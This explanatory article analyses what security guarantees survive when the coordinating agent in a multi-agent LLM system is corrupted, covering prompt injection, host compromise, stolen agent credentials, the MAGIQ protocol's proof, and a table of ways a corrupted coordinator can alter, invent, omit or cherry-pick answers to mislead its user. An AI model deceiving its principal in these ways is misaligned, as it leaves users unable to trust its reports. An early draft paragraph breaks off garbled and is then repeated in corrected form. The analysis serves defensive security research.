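# What stays secure when the coordinating agent in a multi-agent system is corrupted

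## What does a coordinating agent do, and what does it mean for it to be corrupted?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, sending an email or placing an order. It reads the outcome and chooses the next step. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task. Many such systems have a single coordinator, which many papers call the orchestrator. It receives the task, sends requests to other agents, called responders, and returns a result. A user is the person or organisation that owns an agent and sets its limits, and the coordinator's user also gives it the task. Responders often belong to other users, such as a supplier or a bank. Security researchers have begun to ask what all these parties can still rely on if an adversary takes control of the coordinator. The answer depends heavily on what the coordinator normally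 does.

### From task to answer

For example, a buyer needs a machine part, and the buyer's coordinator asks the agents of three suppliers, B, C and D, for a price and reports the cheapest. The true quotes are 410 euros from B, 455 from C and 520 from D. If every agent follows the protocol, the coordinator sends three requests, receives three responses, and tells the buyer that B is cheapest at 410.

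The coordinator first turns the task into requests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its research tool, in which a lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and the boundaries of its task. In the buyer's case, the coordinator writes the text that B, C and D receive, which states the part, the quantity and the delivery date. This text need not include the buyer's own words.

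Then it picks responders. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents, each responder publishes Agent Card. The A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* describes the card as a file with the agent's name, skills, address and authentication requirements. A card is the responder's own account of itself, so the choice is open to influence. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a study of *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026)

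The draft above broke off in a faulty sentence. The complete section, which replaces it, follows.

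## What does a coordinating agent do, and what does it mean for it to be corrupted?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can search a database, send an email or place an order, then read the outcome and choose the next step. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task. Many such systems have a single coordinator (many papers call it the orchestrator), which receives the task, sends requests to other agents and returns a result. The agents that answer are the responders. A user is the person or organisation that owns an agent and sets its limits, and the coordinator's user also gives it the task. Responders often belong to somebody else, such as a supplier or a bank. Security researchers have begun to ask what these parties can still rely on if an adversary takes control of the coordinator. The answer depends heavily on what the coordinator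 normally does.

### From task to answer

Suppose a buyer needs a machine part. The buyer's coordinator asks the agents of three suppliers, B, C and D, for a price and reports the lowest. The true quotes are 410 euros from B, 455 from C and 520 from D. If every agent follows the protocol, the coordinator sends three requests, receives three responses, and tells the buyer that B is cheapest at 410 euros.

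The coordinator first has to turn the task into requests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its research tool, in which a lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and the boundaries of its task. In the buyer's case, the coordinator writes the requests that B, C and D receive, stating the part, the quantity and the delivery date. These requests need not include the buyer's own words.

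The coordinating agent then picks responders. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents, each responder publishes an Agent Card. The A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* describes the card as a file with the agent's name, skills, address and authentication requirements. Responders describe themselves in these cards, so the choice is open to influence. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how displayed identity data can redirect an orchestrator's decisions about its subagents.

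The coordinator also decides how much each responder sees. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent creates sub-agents as it goes and sets the instruction, context, tools and model for every delegation. It keeps delegating until it decides to finish.

The last step is answering the user. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, describes two patterns for this. In a handoff, a specialist agent takes over the conversation with the user. In the other pattern, a manager calls specialists as tools and "keeps ownership of the reply". The buyer's task calls for the second pattern, because somebody has to compare the three quotes and none of the suppliers is a good choice to do it.

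### Why everything runs through it

The buyer and suppliers therefore never communicate directly, and often they could not. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) defines the orchestrator as the agent that the user interacts with and that makes every outbound call for the task. Users may know only that agent, and the agents further down may not know who the user is. In the paper's travel example, the travel agent that receives the request passes the traveller's name and dates on to a hotel's agent, which the traveller never contacted.

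The A2A message format also does not show B who wrote a request. Each message has one of two roles, "agent" if the responder sent it and "user" if the client sent it. The coordinator is the client here, so B receives a message with the role "user" whether the buyer wrote the request, the coordinator paraphrased it or the coordinator made it up.

Some of this separation is useful. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout in which only the orchestrator has a complete view and each downstream agent works without knowing that the others exist. This limits the harm a bad responder can do, but it makes the orchestrator "a single point of control that must remain reliable".

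Not all multi-agent systems route everything through one coordinator. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature, off by default, that lets the user message any member of a team without going through the lead. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) covers systems with no coordinator, where each agent does the part it can and passes the rest to the next. A malicious agent along the way can still pass on a question that contradicts what an earlier agent established.

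The buyer's position is worse because the four agents belong to different organisations. A company that ran all four could read all four logs and work out what happened. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents of different organisations often lack a common authority for identity and keep separate logs, which legal and privacy rules stop them from sharing in full. Systems that span organisations may still be the rarer case in practice. Kochar and colleagues audited 22 technology companies in October 2026 and found 16 that use MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools, in their own products, against 5 that use A2A, a protocol for connecting agents to each other.

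### Three ways to lose the coordinator

The mildest is through text that the coordinator reads. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream, so a sentence in a web page, a database field or a supplier's reply can act as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Naik and colleagues used a single planted database entry to make a coordinator send private data to an attacker. D could try the same by adding to its quote an instruction to report D as the cheapest. If the model follows it, D steers everything the model decides, including the questions it sends, what it passes on and what it reports to the buyer. The program around the model still runs as written. It keeps the keys out of the model's reach (if its developers built it well), counts messages and blocks forbidden calls. D can therefore do only what the model is permitted to do, but that usually includes writing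 the report, which the intact program will sign even if it is false.

A malicious operator or host can do more. The coordinator often runs on a computer that doesn't belong to the buyer. Whoever administers that computer can read the memory, edit the prompt, swap the model, delete the message counter from the program, and copy the keys unless special hardware protects them. Some parties between the coordinator and its model have only part of this access. Kochar and colleagues mention routers such as OpenRouter, which forward requests to model providers and can inspect prompts and tool data. A dishonest router could read all three quotes and presumably change the model's output too, but it would not have the coordinator's keys.

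Stealing the coordinator's keys gives an attacker a different mix of powers. The thief can speak as the coordinator from any machine, request quotes in the buyer's name, place orders and use up the coordinator's allowances. The real coordinator keeps running with its memory and software intact, and a buyer who talks to it still reads 410. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the security firm Wiz had found an open database with around 1.5 million agent credentials at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, an attacker who had them could "fully impersonate any agent on the platform". Thieves have also used such credentials. CyberScoop reported that in August 2025 a group took data from Salesforce customers with access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales, and that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Both cases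 involved tokens that work like passwords. A stolen signing key is worse in one respect, because the thief can also produce lasting evidence in the victim's name.

In the strongest case, the adversary has the coordinator's keys and memory and full control over what it does. "Corrupted" without qualification means this case. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a proposal for limiting agents' authority, lists it separately from injected text. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick et al., 2026), a system with security proofs for communication between agents, assumes an adversary who can also run copies of a corrupted agent on other machines, coordinate all the corrupted agents, and read, delay, drop or inject messages on the network.

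Researchers measure guarantees against full corruption because a fully corrupted coordinator can do anything a hijacker, a host or a thief can do, so a guarantee that holds against it holds against all of them. A guarantee against a weaker adversary may not hold against a stronger one. For example, a message counter inside the coordinator's own program restrains a hijacked model, but a host can delete it. Muruaga applies similar reasoning to testing. The evaluation inserts the harmful tool call directly into the run rather than waiting to see whether a model falls for an injection, so the outcome depends only on checks outside the model.

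This is a strict standard, and a defence that fails it may still be worth having. But even this adversary does not hold the keys of the buyer or of honest suppliers, and it cannot break the cryptography.

Corruption is also different from error. An honest coordinator follows the protocol, but its model may misread 410 as 470 and recommend C. The buyer sees the same wrong report whether the coordinator is corrupted or mistaken.

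### What there is to protect, and how well

| Property | Meaning in this setting | A failure in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only the intended parties learn a piece of information | C learns B's price before making its own offer |
| Integrity | Tasks and answers arrive as their authors wrote them | B's 410 reaches the buyer as 470 |
| Authentication | Each party can check who is at the other end | The coordinator invents a response and presents it as B's |
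| Accountability | Evidence ties an act to the party that did it, and to no one else | The buyer blames B for a price that B never gave |
| Availability | The user gets an answer in reasonable time, and responders stay able to work | The coordinator never reports back, or floods D with requests |

A message can be altered between sender and recipient even if every channel it crosses protects its integrity. If one encrypted channel connects B to the coordinator and another connects the coordinator to the buyer, nobody on the network can change a byte in either. But the coordinator can decrypt 410 from the first channel and write 470 to the second, which then delivers 470 intact. The buyer needs end-to-end integrity, which the two channels don't provide because the coordinator is an endpoint of both.

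For any of these properties, a mechanism can prevent a violation, detect it or prove who did it. Prevention means that the adversary cannot cause the violation. For example, if B refuses every request beyond an agreed number, it never produces the extra answers. Detection means that an honest party notices the violation, perhaps too late. Proof means evidence that would convince an outsider who trusts neither side, such as a court.

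Detecting that a coordinator is corrupted falls far short of proving it. Say the corrupted coordinator reports C as the cheapest at 455. The buyer calls B, hears "410", and now knows that something is wrong. But the coordinator's operator can reply that B quoted 470 at the time and has since lowered its price, and a court cannot tell whether that is true. A quote with B's digital signature proves what B offered, but not that the coordinator received it. To prove that too, the buyer would want a signed acknowledgement from the coordinator, along with its signed report. If a thief has the coordinator's keys, even this evidence shows only which key was used, not who used it.

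Prevention also has a limit. Muruaga expressly does not try to stop a compromised agent from making a poor choice within its authority, and naming C is such a choice, since the coordinator's job is to name a supplier. When availability fails, the buyer soon notices the silence but can hardly prove who is at fault, because the network may have lost the message.

### The cryptographic tools

Avizheh and colleagues build their system largely from five standard tools, which also appear in much of the other work on the problem.

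A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody can feasibly work back from an output to an input or find two inputs with the same output. Someone who publishes a document's hash therefore cannot later pass off a different document as the original. But a hash does not always hide its input. If D publishes the hash of "520 euros", a competitor can hash every price up to 1,000 euros and look for the match. To prevent this, D has to combine the price with a long random number before hashing it.

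A hash chain applies the function again and again. As a toy version, take the rule "square the number, add 7, keep the last two digits". Starting from 23, it gives

23 → 36 → 3 → 16.

The buyer signs the end value, 16, and the coordinator keeps the rest of the chain secret. With its first request to B, the coordinator reveals 3, and B checks that 3 leads to 16. The second request reveals 36, which leads to 3, and the third reveals 23. The chain is then used up, having provided one token for each of three messages, and B could check every token without help. The toy rule is too weak for real use, because a cheat would soon find that 4 leads to 23 and use it as a fourth token. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, so a search is hopeless.

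A Merkle tree commits to many values at once. To build one over four quotes, you hash each quote, hash the results in pairs, and then hash the two resulting hashes together to get a single root. To prove that a quote is in the tree, someone provides the quote and two neighbouring hashes, and the checker uses them to recompute the root. The proof grows slowly, to about 10 hashes for a thousand values and 20 for a million.

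A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. When B gets a request with a valid tag, B can conclude that the coordinator sent it, because only the two of them have the key and B did not write it. An outsider can't tell which of the two computed a tag. If the coordinator shows the buyer a response of 470 euros with a valid tag under the key it shares with B, the coordinator could have computed that tag itself.

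A digital signature removes this ambiguity. B signs with a private key that only B holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The standard security requirement is that an adversary cannot sign a new message, even after obtaining signatures on other messages of its choice. If the buyer sees the signed quote, the coordinator can no longer change 410 to 470 unnoticed. It can still withhold B's quote and pass on only those of C and D, whose signatures are valid. The buyer must also know which public key is B's. If the coordinator supplies that information, it can generate its own key, claim that it is B's and use it to sign any price.

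## Which guarantees have been proved for a corrupted coordinator?

Hashes, MACs and signatures each do one narrow job, and a system that combines them can easily be insecure even when each tool is sound. MAGIQ (Avizheh et al., May 2026) includes a security proof for the whole system that covers the case where an adversary controls the coordinator. Under this proof, a supplier dealing with a corrupted coordinator has substantial protection, but the buyer who owns that coordinator has much less.

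*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) also treats the agent as untrusted, assuming that it may pick the wrong service, alter parameters or repeat requests. It examines four payment protocols with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, whereas MAGIQ deals with one agent that collects answers from many others.

### The parties and their sessions

MAGIQ has users, agents, a Provider, a certificate authority and a clock. The Provider keeps the registry of agents and decides which agent may contact which, but it does not carry their messages. The certificate authority certifies that a public key belongs to a particular user. All parties read the same clock, so a deadline falls at the same moment for both ends of a session.

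Much of this comes from an earlier system, SAGA, which also relies on a trusted Provider. *SAGA* (2025) describes tests against eight kinds of attacking agent, such as one that presents an expired token and one that tries to register copies of itself. Such tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of, while a proof is meant to cover every attack within a stated model. Avizheh and colleagues' experiments measure only speed and traffic, with no attacker present, so their security claims rest on the proof alone.

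Agents communicate in two kinds of session. A two-agent session connects an initiator to one responder. A composite session is a set of two-agent sessions that a single coordinator holds with several responders, under one overall budget. The buyer's request for three quotes would be a composite session, made up of a two-agent session with each of B, C and D.

### Registration and authorisation

The buyer must register first. They choose an identifier and a password, generate one key pair for signing and another for encrypted connections, and get the certificate authority to certify both public keys. The Provider checks the buyer's real-world identity through an outside login service and opens an account.

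The buyer then registers the coordinator, which takes two more key pairs, one for signing and one for connections. The buyer signs a statement that ties the coordinator's name to its signing key, and another that covers its network address, its connection key and the Provider's keys. The name contains the buyer's identifier, so anyone who deals with the coordinator can tell whose agent it is. The buyer also submits the coordinator's contact rules. The Provider checks that the name and address are new, verifies the signatures and stores the entry. The suppliers register their agents in the same way.

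An adversary who corrupts the coordinator gets the coordinator's private keys. The buyer's signing key stays with the buyer's software, which the proof assumes to be honest. In Avizheh and colleagues' experiments, however, users and their agents shared a machine. A malicious host of such a machine could presumably take the buyer's key too, and the theorem does not cover that case.

To contact B, the coordinator sends the Provider both agents' names. The Provider checks both owners' rules, which might, for example, allow email agents from a certain company to open 10 sessions. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. If both owners allow the contact, the Provider sets a counter to the lower of their allowances and reduces it by one for every authorisation. It then sends the coordinator B's address and keys, with a signature that serves as an entry token. The token contains a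 fresh number, which B remembers so that nobody can use the same token twice.

Avizheh and colleagues write this token in two ways. The signed data include the coordinator's name and key in the description of the Provider's step, but not in the formula for B's later check. An implementation needs to include them, because otherwise B could not tell from the token whether the agent presenting it is the one the Provider authorised.

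### The handshake

The session between the coordinator and B then starts as follows.

1. The coordinator picks a random value r₁ and builds a hash chain for its messages to B. The buyer's software signs the end value and the length of the chain.
2. The coordinator sends B a signed opening message with r₁, its credentials, its message and time budgets and its first token from the chain. It attaches the Provider's entry token and the buyer's signature.
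3. B verifies the signatures of the Provider, the coordinator and the buyer. It looks up the limits that its own user has set, starts its counters and works out when the session will expire.
4. B builds a hash chain of its own, which its user signs, and picks a random value r₂. B can now compute the session key k = H(r₁, r₂), where H is the hash function.
5. B replies with r₂, its own budgets and its first token, and adds a MAC under k. Once the coordinator has r₂, it can compute k as well.

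After that, each message contains a request or an answer, the tokens that count it, and a MAC. The exchange may run over several network connections. It stops when the task is finished, a budget is used up, or time runs out. The coordinator signs only the opening message, and B's quote of 410 euros has a MAC.

In a composite session, the coordinator first works out which responders it needs and prepares all the chains. The buyer's software combines the chains' end values in a Merkle tree and signs the root. Each responder then gets the signed root and a short proof that its chain belongs to the tree. The rest of the handshake is the same.

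MAGIQ adds little delay. Each user and each agent generates long-term keys once, which takes about 36 seconds. With one coordinator and two responders, the protocol added about a third of a second to tasks on which the language models spent between 10 and 67 seconds. The increase in traffic is more noticeable, with session setup taking 89 kilobytes, compared with 2 in SAGA, because MAGIQ uses large signatures and certificates designed to withstand quantum computers.

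### Comparing the protocol with an ideal one

MAGIQ defines security using a method called universal composability, which Canetti (2001) sets out in *Universally Composable Security* by comparing two worlds. In the ideal world, the parties run no protocol and hand everything to an imagined trusted party, called the ideal functionality, that nobody can corrupt and that does exactly what the designers want. For a session in MAGIQ, the ideal functionality looks up whether the Provider authorised the contact, counts the messages, reads the clock, runs the agents' programs on each other's messages and stops when a limit is reached. In the real world, there is only the protocol. It counts as secure if any damage an adversary can do in the real world is also possible in the ideal one.

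Canetti turns this into a test with a program called the environment. It chooses the inputs of all the parties, sees the outputs of the honest ones and can talk to the adversary at any moment. At the end it outputs one bit, its guess about which world it is in. In the ideal world it faces a simulator, an adversary whose job is to make everything look like the real protocol. The protocol passes if for every real adversary A there is a simulator S such that, for every environment Z, the difference

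| Pr[Z outputs 1 with the protocol and A] − Pr[Z outputs 1 with the functionality and S] |

is negligible, meaning that it quickly shrinks towards nothing as the keys get longer. All these programs have to finish in a realistic amount of time, since an environment with unlimited time could simply break the cryptography.

Letting the environment talk to the adversary throughout the run makes the test harder to pass. The stricter test is needed because, as Canetti points out, some protocols satisfy an older definition, in which the environment acts only before and after the run, but fail when two copies run at once under a coordinated attack. A coordinator that negotiates with three suppliers in parallel is also running several copies at once. A protocol that passes the stricter test stays secure alongside any number of other protocols, and designers can use it as a component in a larger one.

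But the result can only be as strong as the functionality. *PRETTINESS* (2026), a paper on a system for managing attributes, describes how the adversary sends corruption messages to a special interface of the functionality, which has to specify the effect of each one. The protocol may permit whatever this interface permits, and the theorem is still true.

MAGIQ's functionalities let an adversary who corrupts the coordinator replace the task and the result, end the session early, and replace the policy that the user set for the coordinator. In the protocol, B accepts only a hash chain that the buyer has signed, but the functionality accepts the new policy without a signature. Taken literally, then, the theorem guarantees the limits that B's owner set for B, but not the limits that the buyer set for the coordinator.

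### What the simulator has to do

Suppose the adversary controls the coordinator and B is honest. In the ideal world, B communicates only with the trusted party, so the simulator must produce B's messages to the coordinator. The substitution must be undetectable to both the coordinator and the environment.

The simulator also has to work out the corrupted coordinator's input, because the trusted party needs an input from every participant and a corrupted participant does not announce its own. Bar-Ilan University's *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2015), a set of lecture slides, calls this step input extraction. If the simulator extracts the wrong input, the honest parties' outputs differ between the two worlds, and the environment can tell the worlds apart.

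In MAGIQ, the simulator first plays the Provider and the certificate authority. It issues an entry token if the contact rules allow the session and the counter has not run out. When the opening message arrives, the simulator checks the signatures and recovers the task from its hash in the session identifier. Recovering an input from its hash is normally impossible, but the proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns a random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. The simulator can search the record of queries to the oracle for the text that produced the hash, then submit that text to the trusted party as the coordinator's task.

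The simulator receives B's budgets from the trusted party. It picks a random value, builds a hash chain of the right length for B and sends a plausible reply. For each later request, it checks the MAC and the token and aborts the session if either is wrong. Otherwise, it runs B's program on the request and sends back the answer.

The simulator extracts the coordinator's task, even if the buyer asked for something else. If the buyer wanted the cheapest part but the coordinator hashed the words "find out what B charges its other customers", the simulator extracts those words as the task, and the simulation still works. In a composite session, the simulator likewise takes each responder's subtask directly from the corrupted coordinator.

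The simulator also runs B's program itself, which is odd. In Canetti's account, a simulation shows that the adversary learns nothing extra because the simulator works only from the corrupted parties' inputs and outputs. MAGIQ's simulator also has the honest parties' code. If B's price list counts as part of B's code, a successful simulation shows little about how well that list is protected from the coordinator. Language models create a second problem, because the functionality and the simulator each run B's program, and two runs of a model on the same request can produce different quotes. The published proof does not cover how to keep them consistent. Both problems look fixable. For example, the functionality could pass B's actual answer to a corrupted coordinator, which is entitled to see it anyway.

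### The theorem

Roughly, the theorem is that no environment can distinguish MAGIQ's protocols from four ideal functionalities, one each for registration, authorisation, two-agent sessions and composite sessions. It assumes that encrypted connections work perfectly, the certificate authority is honest, everyone reads the same clock, the hash function behaves like a random oracle, and signatures cannot be forged. It also assumes that the adversary chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol begins.

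Each functionality has one lemma. The lemma about composite sessions uses the one about two-agent sessions as a component, which is the kind of reuse Canetti's framework was designed to support.

Most of the assumptions are standard in this kind of work, and a reader who trusts online banking already accepts several of them. In the model, the certificate authority works like a noticeboard that accepts one entry per identity and never changes or withdraws it, so the theorem does not cover the case where the buyer discovers that a thief has the coordinator's keys and wants to cancel them. The model also doesn't let a clock run slow, since only the environment can advance the time. In practice, a supplier whose clock lost ten minutes during a session would keep that session open ten minutes too long.

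### What survives corruption

Avizheh and colleagues claim five properties, and what each guarantees depends on who is corrupted. The middle column of the table covers the case where the adversary controls the coordinator and the responder is honest.

| Property | All agents honest | Coordinator corrupted | Both ends of a session corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Outsiders learn only such things as message lengths and timing | The adversary reads everything the coordinator sends or receives, and learns the responder's budgets. Sessions between other, honest agents stay private | Nothing in the session is secret |
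| Authentication | Each end knows which agent it is dealing with, and whose agent that is | The responder knows that the coordinator's keys are in use. The coordinator cannot pose as an honest agent | The two can play each other's part, but cannot pose as an honest agent |
| Message integrity | Messages arrive unchanged, once and in order | The same, between coordinator and responder. What the coordinator tells the user is not covered | The two can write any transcript they like |
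| Accountability | Each message is traceable to an agent and its user, according to the claim | The functionality can name the agent whose invalid message ended the session. A well-formed lie ends nothing | The transcript is no evidence of what happened |
| Authorisation | Contact rules and session counts hold, with the lower of the two message budgets and of the two time budgets | The Provider still refuses forbidden contacts. The responder still enforces its own message and time limits | The Provider can refuse a token, but the two can talk elsewhere, without limit |

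The right-hand column is mostly inference. Avizheh and colleagues say they guarantee no message budget when both ends are corrupted, and they do not simulate that case. The rest of the column is inferred from what two agents can do when one adversary holds both sets of keys. They also claim that the lower of the two message budgets applies as long as one end is honest. The middle column leaves this claim out because the functionality lets the adversary change a corrupted agent's policy.

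Message integrity protects task messages only in transit between two agents, so it still holds if the coordinator reports B's 410 to the buyer as 470. The buyer cannot check B's MAC without a session with B or a copy of the session key, and has neither. The functionality also allows this change, because the coordinator's report to the buyer is the output of the task, which the adversary may replace. Authentication is similarly limited, since B can be certain that the buyer's coordinator sent a question but have no reason to think that the buyer wanted it asked.

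*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* lists MAGIQ with other governance systems and observes that such systems limit what an agent may do but don't establish that it does its work faithfully. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru co-wrote both this paper and MAGIQ.

The guarantees in the middle column are still useful. Even if the coordinator is corrupted, B can refuse an eleventh request after agreeing to ten. The coordinator cannot reach a supplier as an authorised agent if the Provider refuses to connect them, and it cannot impersonate B to C. These protections work because an honest party, either the responder or the Provider, checks the coordinator's actions. But only the corrupted coordinator has checked the report that reaches the buyer.

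### The limits of the proof

Avizheh and colleagues assume that corruption happens before the run starts. They call this a common simplification, which is fair. In practice, a coordinator may well start out honest and be taken over during the run, when it reads an injected instruction in D's reply. The study of hop-by-hop delegation explicitly includes agents that an attacker compromises at runtime.

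The timing of the corruption also matters less for the suppliers than one might expect. An adversary who controls the coordinator from the start can let it behave correctly until five past nine and misbehave afterwards. To B, this looks exactly like a late takeover, so B's limits should hold in both cases. But a theorem about early corruption does not show that quotes exchanged at nine o'clock, before a late takeover, stay secret after it. Avizheh and colleagues say that stealing long-term keys would not expose past session keys, but they leave the proof to future work. An adversary who gets into the coordinator's memory can also read any old quotes still stored there without session keys.

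Everything in the authorisation row depends on the Provider being honest. Avizheh and colleagues describe it as a party that follows the rules but may be curious, and they prove nothing about what it could learn. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a malicious Provider in SAGA can admit users without checking who they are and let agents make contacts that their owners have forbidden. MAGIQ gives its Provider the same jobs, so it probably has similar problems.

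The model covers only one hop. If B's agent asks a steel supplier for a price before it answers, the functionality treats that exchange as part of B's computation. The proof therefore does not track the buyer's data to the steel supplier or count the messages that B sends there. Avizheh and colleagues left out longer chains because they would have made the analysis very complex. A buyer can still use MAGIQ for each link of such a chain, but the proof would not cover the chain as a whole.

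The coordinator has to fix its plan in advance, naming all its responders before it contacts any of them. This works for the three quotes, but if C is out of stock and the coordinator wants to try a fourth supplier, E, it needs a dynamic plan. Many real coordinators plan dynamically, including AOrchestra, which creates its sub-agents as it goes. Avizheh and colleagues have a version for dynamic plans, in which the buyer gives the coordinator a supply of single-use signing keys so that it can add responders later. They describe its functionality and say that their analysis extends to it, but leave the complete proof to a full version of the paper.

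The published proof for composite sessions has three cases: everyone is honest, only the coordinator is corrupted, or the responders are corrupted and the coordinator is honest. It has no separate case for a corrupted coordinator with some corrupted responders. A buyer has good reason to fear this attack, because D, the most expensive supplier, has an obvious motive to take over the coordinator. B is probably still safe in its own session, because the lemma about two-agent sessions applies to a corrupted coordinator and an honest B, whatever D is doing elsewhere. The properties that span several sessions, especially the overall message budget, are less certain, because the coordinator and D can exchange as many messages as they like and neither will report it.

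The last gap is that Avizheh and colleagues describe the simulator but leave the hybrid games to the full version. Hybrid games are the small steps by which a proof of this type normally moves from the real world to the ideal one. For each step, the proof shows that an environment which noticed the change could also break a particular cryptographic tool, for instance by forging a signature. Without the games, a reader can see how the simulation is supposed to work but cannot check why an environment would not notice the difference.

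The omission matters because one step of the published simulation seems to be wrong as printed. The simulator can set the random oracle's hash of an input only if that input has no hash yet. For each new request from a corrupted coordinator, the simulator tries to set the hash of the new token to the previous token, and it aborts if this fails. But a coordinator that built its chain properly has already computed that hash. The simulator would therefore abort on a genuine token and accept an invented one, which is the opposite of what the real B does. The repair is probably simple, since the simulator could query the oracle for the hash and compare it with the previous token, as B does. The shorter proof sketch in the body of the paper describes checking the tokens rather than trying to set their hashes.

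## Can a corrupted coordinator replace the task and the result?

A corrupted coordinator can replace both the task and the result in the usual design, where the buyer gives the task to the coordinator and receives the result only from it. Avizheh and colleagues accept that if the coordinator is corrupted, "there is no guarantee that it performs the task correctly". Replacing the task also lets the adversary change the requests the coordinator sends and the order in which it calls the responders.

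A security proof allows a corrupted coordinator to replace the task and the result because, by convention, the adversary decides what a corrupted participant hands to the trusted party and what it passes on to others. A rule that the coordinator must hand in the buyer's real task would be pointless, because a corrupted coordinator can ignore that task in the actual protocol.

Without the permission, the theorem would be false. Suppose the ideal functionality always gave the buyer the true result, B at 410 euros. The environment could run the protocol with a corrupted coordinator that reports C at 455 euros. The buyer would then output 455 in the real world and 410 in the ideal one, so the environment could distinguish the two worlds whatever the simulator did.

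Avizheh and colleagues state the permission to replace the task and the result in their description of composite sessions with dynamic plans. Their formal definitions include a message that lets the adversary change a corrupted agent's policy, but none for changing the task or the result, and the task comes straight from the buyer. In the proof for fixed plans, however, each subtask comes from the corrupted coordinator, so the proof needs the same permission. Presumably both definitions should include it.

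### Why the buyer cannot tell

Suppose that on Monday B raises its price to 470 euros, C quotes 455 and D quotes 520, and an honest coordinator reports C as the cheapest at 455. On Tuesday B quotes 410, but the coordinator is now corrupted and sends the buyer Monday's report again, word for word.

Let v be everything the buyer receives, and let f be any rule that turns v into "accept" or "reject". Since v is the same on Monday and Tuesday, f(v) is the same too, so the buyer either accepts both Monday's true report and Tuesday's false one or rejects both. A randomized rule accepts with equal probability on both days. Asking the coordinator for more detail doesn't help, because it can also make up the individual quotes, their arrival times and a covering note from B.

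The argument holds as long as everything the buyer sees comes through the coordinator and the coordinator could have produced all of it alone. It no longer holds if the buyer phones B or if B signs the quote. It also doesn't apply to tasks whose answers the buyer can check. If the buyer asks for the factors of 8,051 and the coordinator returns 83 and 97, the buyer can check the answer by multiplying them, without trusting anyone. The buyer can't check a price this way, because 410 euros is the right answer only if B really offered it.

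A buyer's background knowledge gives a little protection. A buyer who paid 400 euros last month would question a reported price of 900. A careful adversary therefore stays within prices the buyer finds plausible, which limits the damage on any one purchase.

### Why the responder cannot tell either

B can't tell whether a request serves the buyer's task. B learns only that the buyer allowed a certain number of messages from the buyer's signature on the Merkle root and the chain length. The signature doesn't cover any text about a machine part, and Avizheh and colleagues note that a responder doesn't need to know the task.

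In MAGIQ's model, the tokens depend on the task, because the session identifier contains a hash of the task and goes into every step of the hash chain. This could tie the buyer's signature to the task, but only if the buyer's software checked the connection, which the published protocol doesn't have it do. The software receives only the end values of the chains, which don't reveal what went into them, so a corrupted coordinator can get the buyer's signature on chains it built for a task of its own. B can't detect this because it has no copy of the buyer's task to compare with the hash. If the buyer signed the task itself, B could check that signature.

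### Seven ways to mislead the buyer

| Move | In the example | What the suppliers see |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an answer | B quotes 410 and the coordinator reports 470 | Ordinary requests |
| Inventing an answer | The coordinator never contacts B but reports that B wants 470 | B sees nothing |
| Omitting an answer | The coordinator reports C at 455 and D at 520 and leaves B out | Ordinary requests |
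| Choosing among repeated answers | The coordinator asks B several times and reports the highest quote | B sees near-identical requests |
| Changing the question | The buyer can wait two weeks, but the coordinator asks B for next-day delivery, which costs 470 | B sees an ordinary request for next-day delivery |
| Misleading synthesis | The coordinator reports all three prices correctly but recommends C, claiming without grounds that B delivers late | Ordinary requests |
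| Stopping | The coordinator ends the run before B answers, or never reports | B's session breaks off, or ends normally |

Altering and inventing a quote both put a price in the report that B never gave, so a quote signed by B would expose them. The other moves don't require a forged price. If the coordinator asks B about next-day delivery, B answers 470, and its signature on that price would be genuine. Misleading synthesis may not involve a false statement, since the coordinator can praise C's strengths and say little about B's.

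A corrupted coordinator can often get the answer it wants by repeating a question, because responders are often language models, whose answers vary. Suppose B's agent quotes 410 nine times out of ten and 470 the rest of the time. If the coordinator asks once, it has a 10% chance of getting a 470. If it asks five times, the chance of at least one 470 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A message budget limits the number of tries, but a budget that allows ten answers still gives the adversary about a 65% chance. B could prevent this by taking its prices from a fixed list.

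It is hard to treat stopping as evidence that a coordinator is corrupted, because honest coordinators also stop. In MAGIQ, the agent that opened a session may end it at any time. A corrupted coordinator can end its session with B and tell the buyer that B did not reply.

### A corrupted coordinator in a debate

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question and check each other's work, which might dilute the coordinator's power. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well debate withstands six families of attack, one of which is a compromised coordinator.

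Their standard set-up has one coordinator and five debaters. The coordinator writes a description of the task and sends it to all five. Each debater proposes an answer with reasons and evidence, reads the other four answers, and then revises its own. After this single round of debate, the coordinator reads the five final answers and produces the result. Debaters may read files and search documents, but only the coordinator may use tools that change something.

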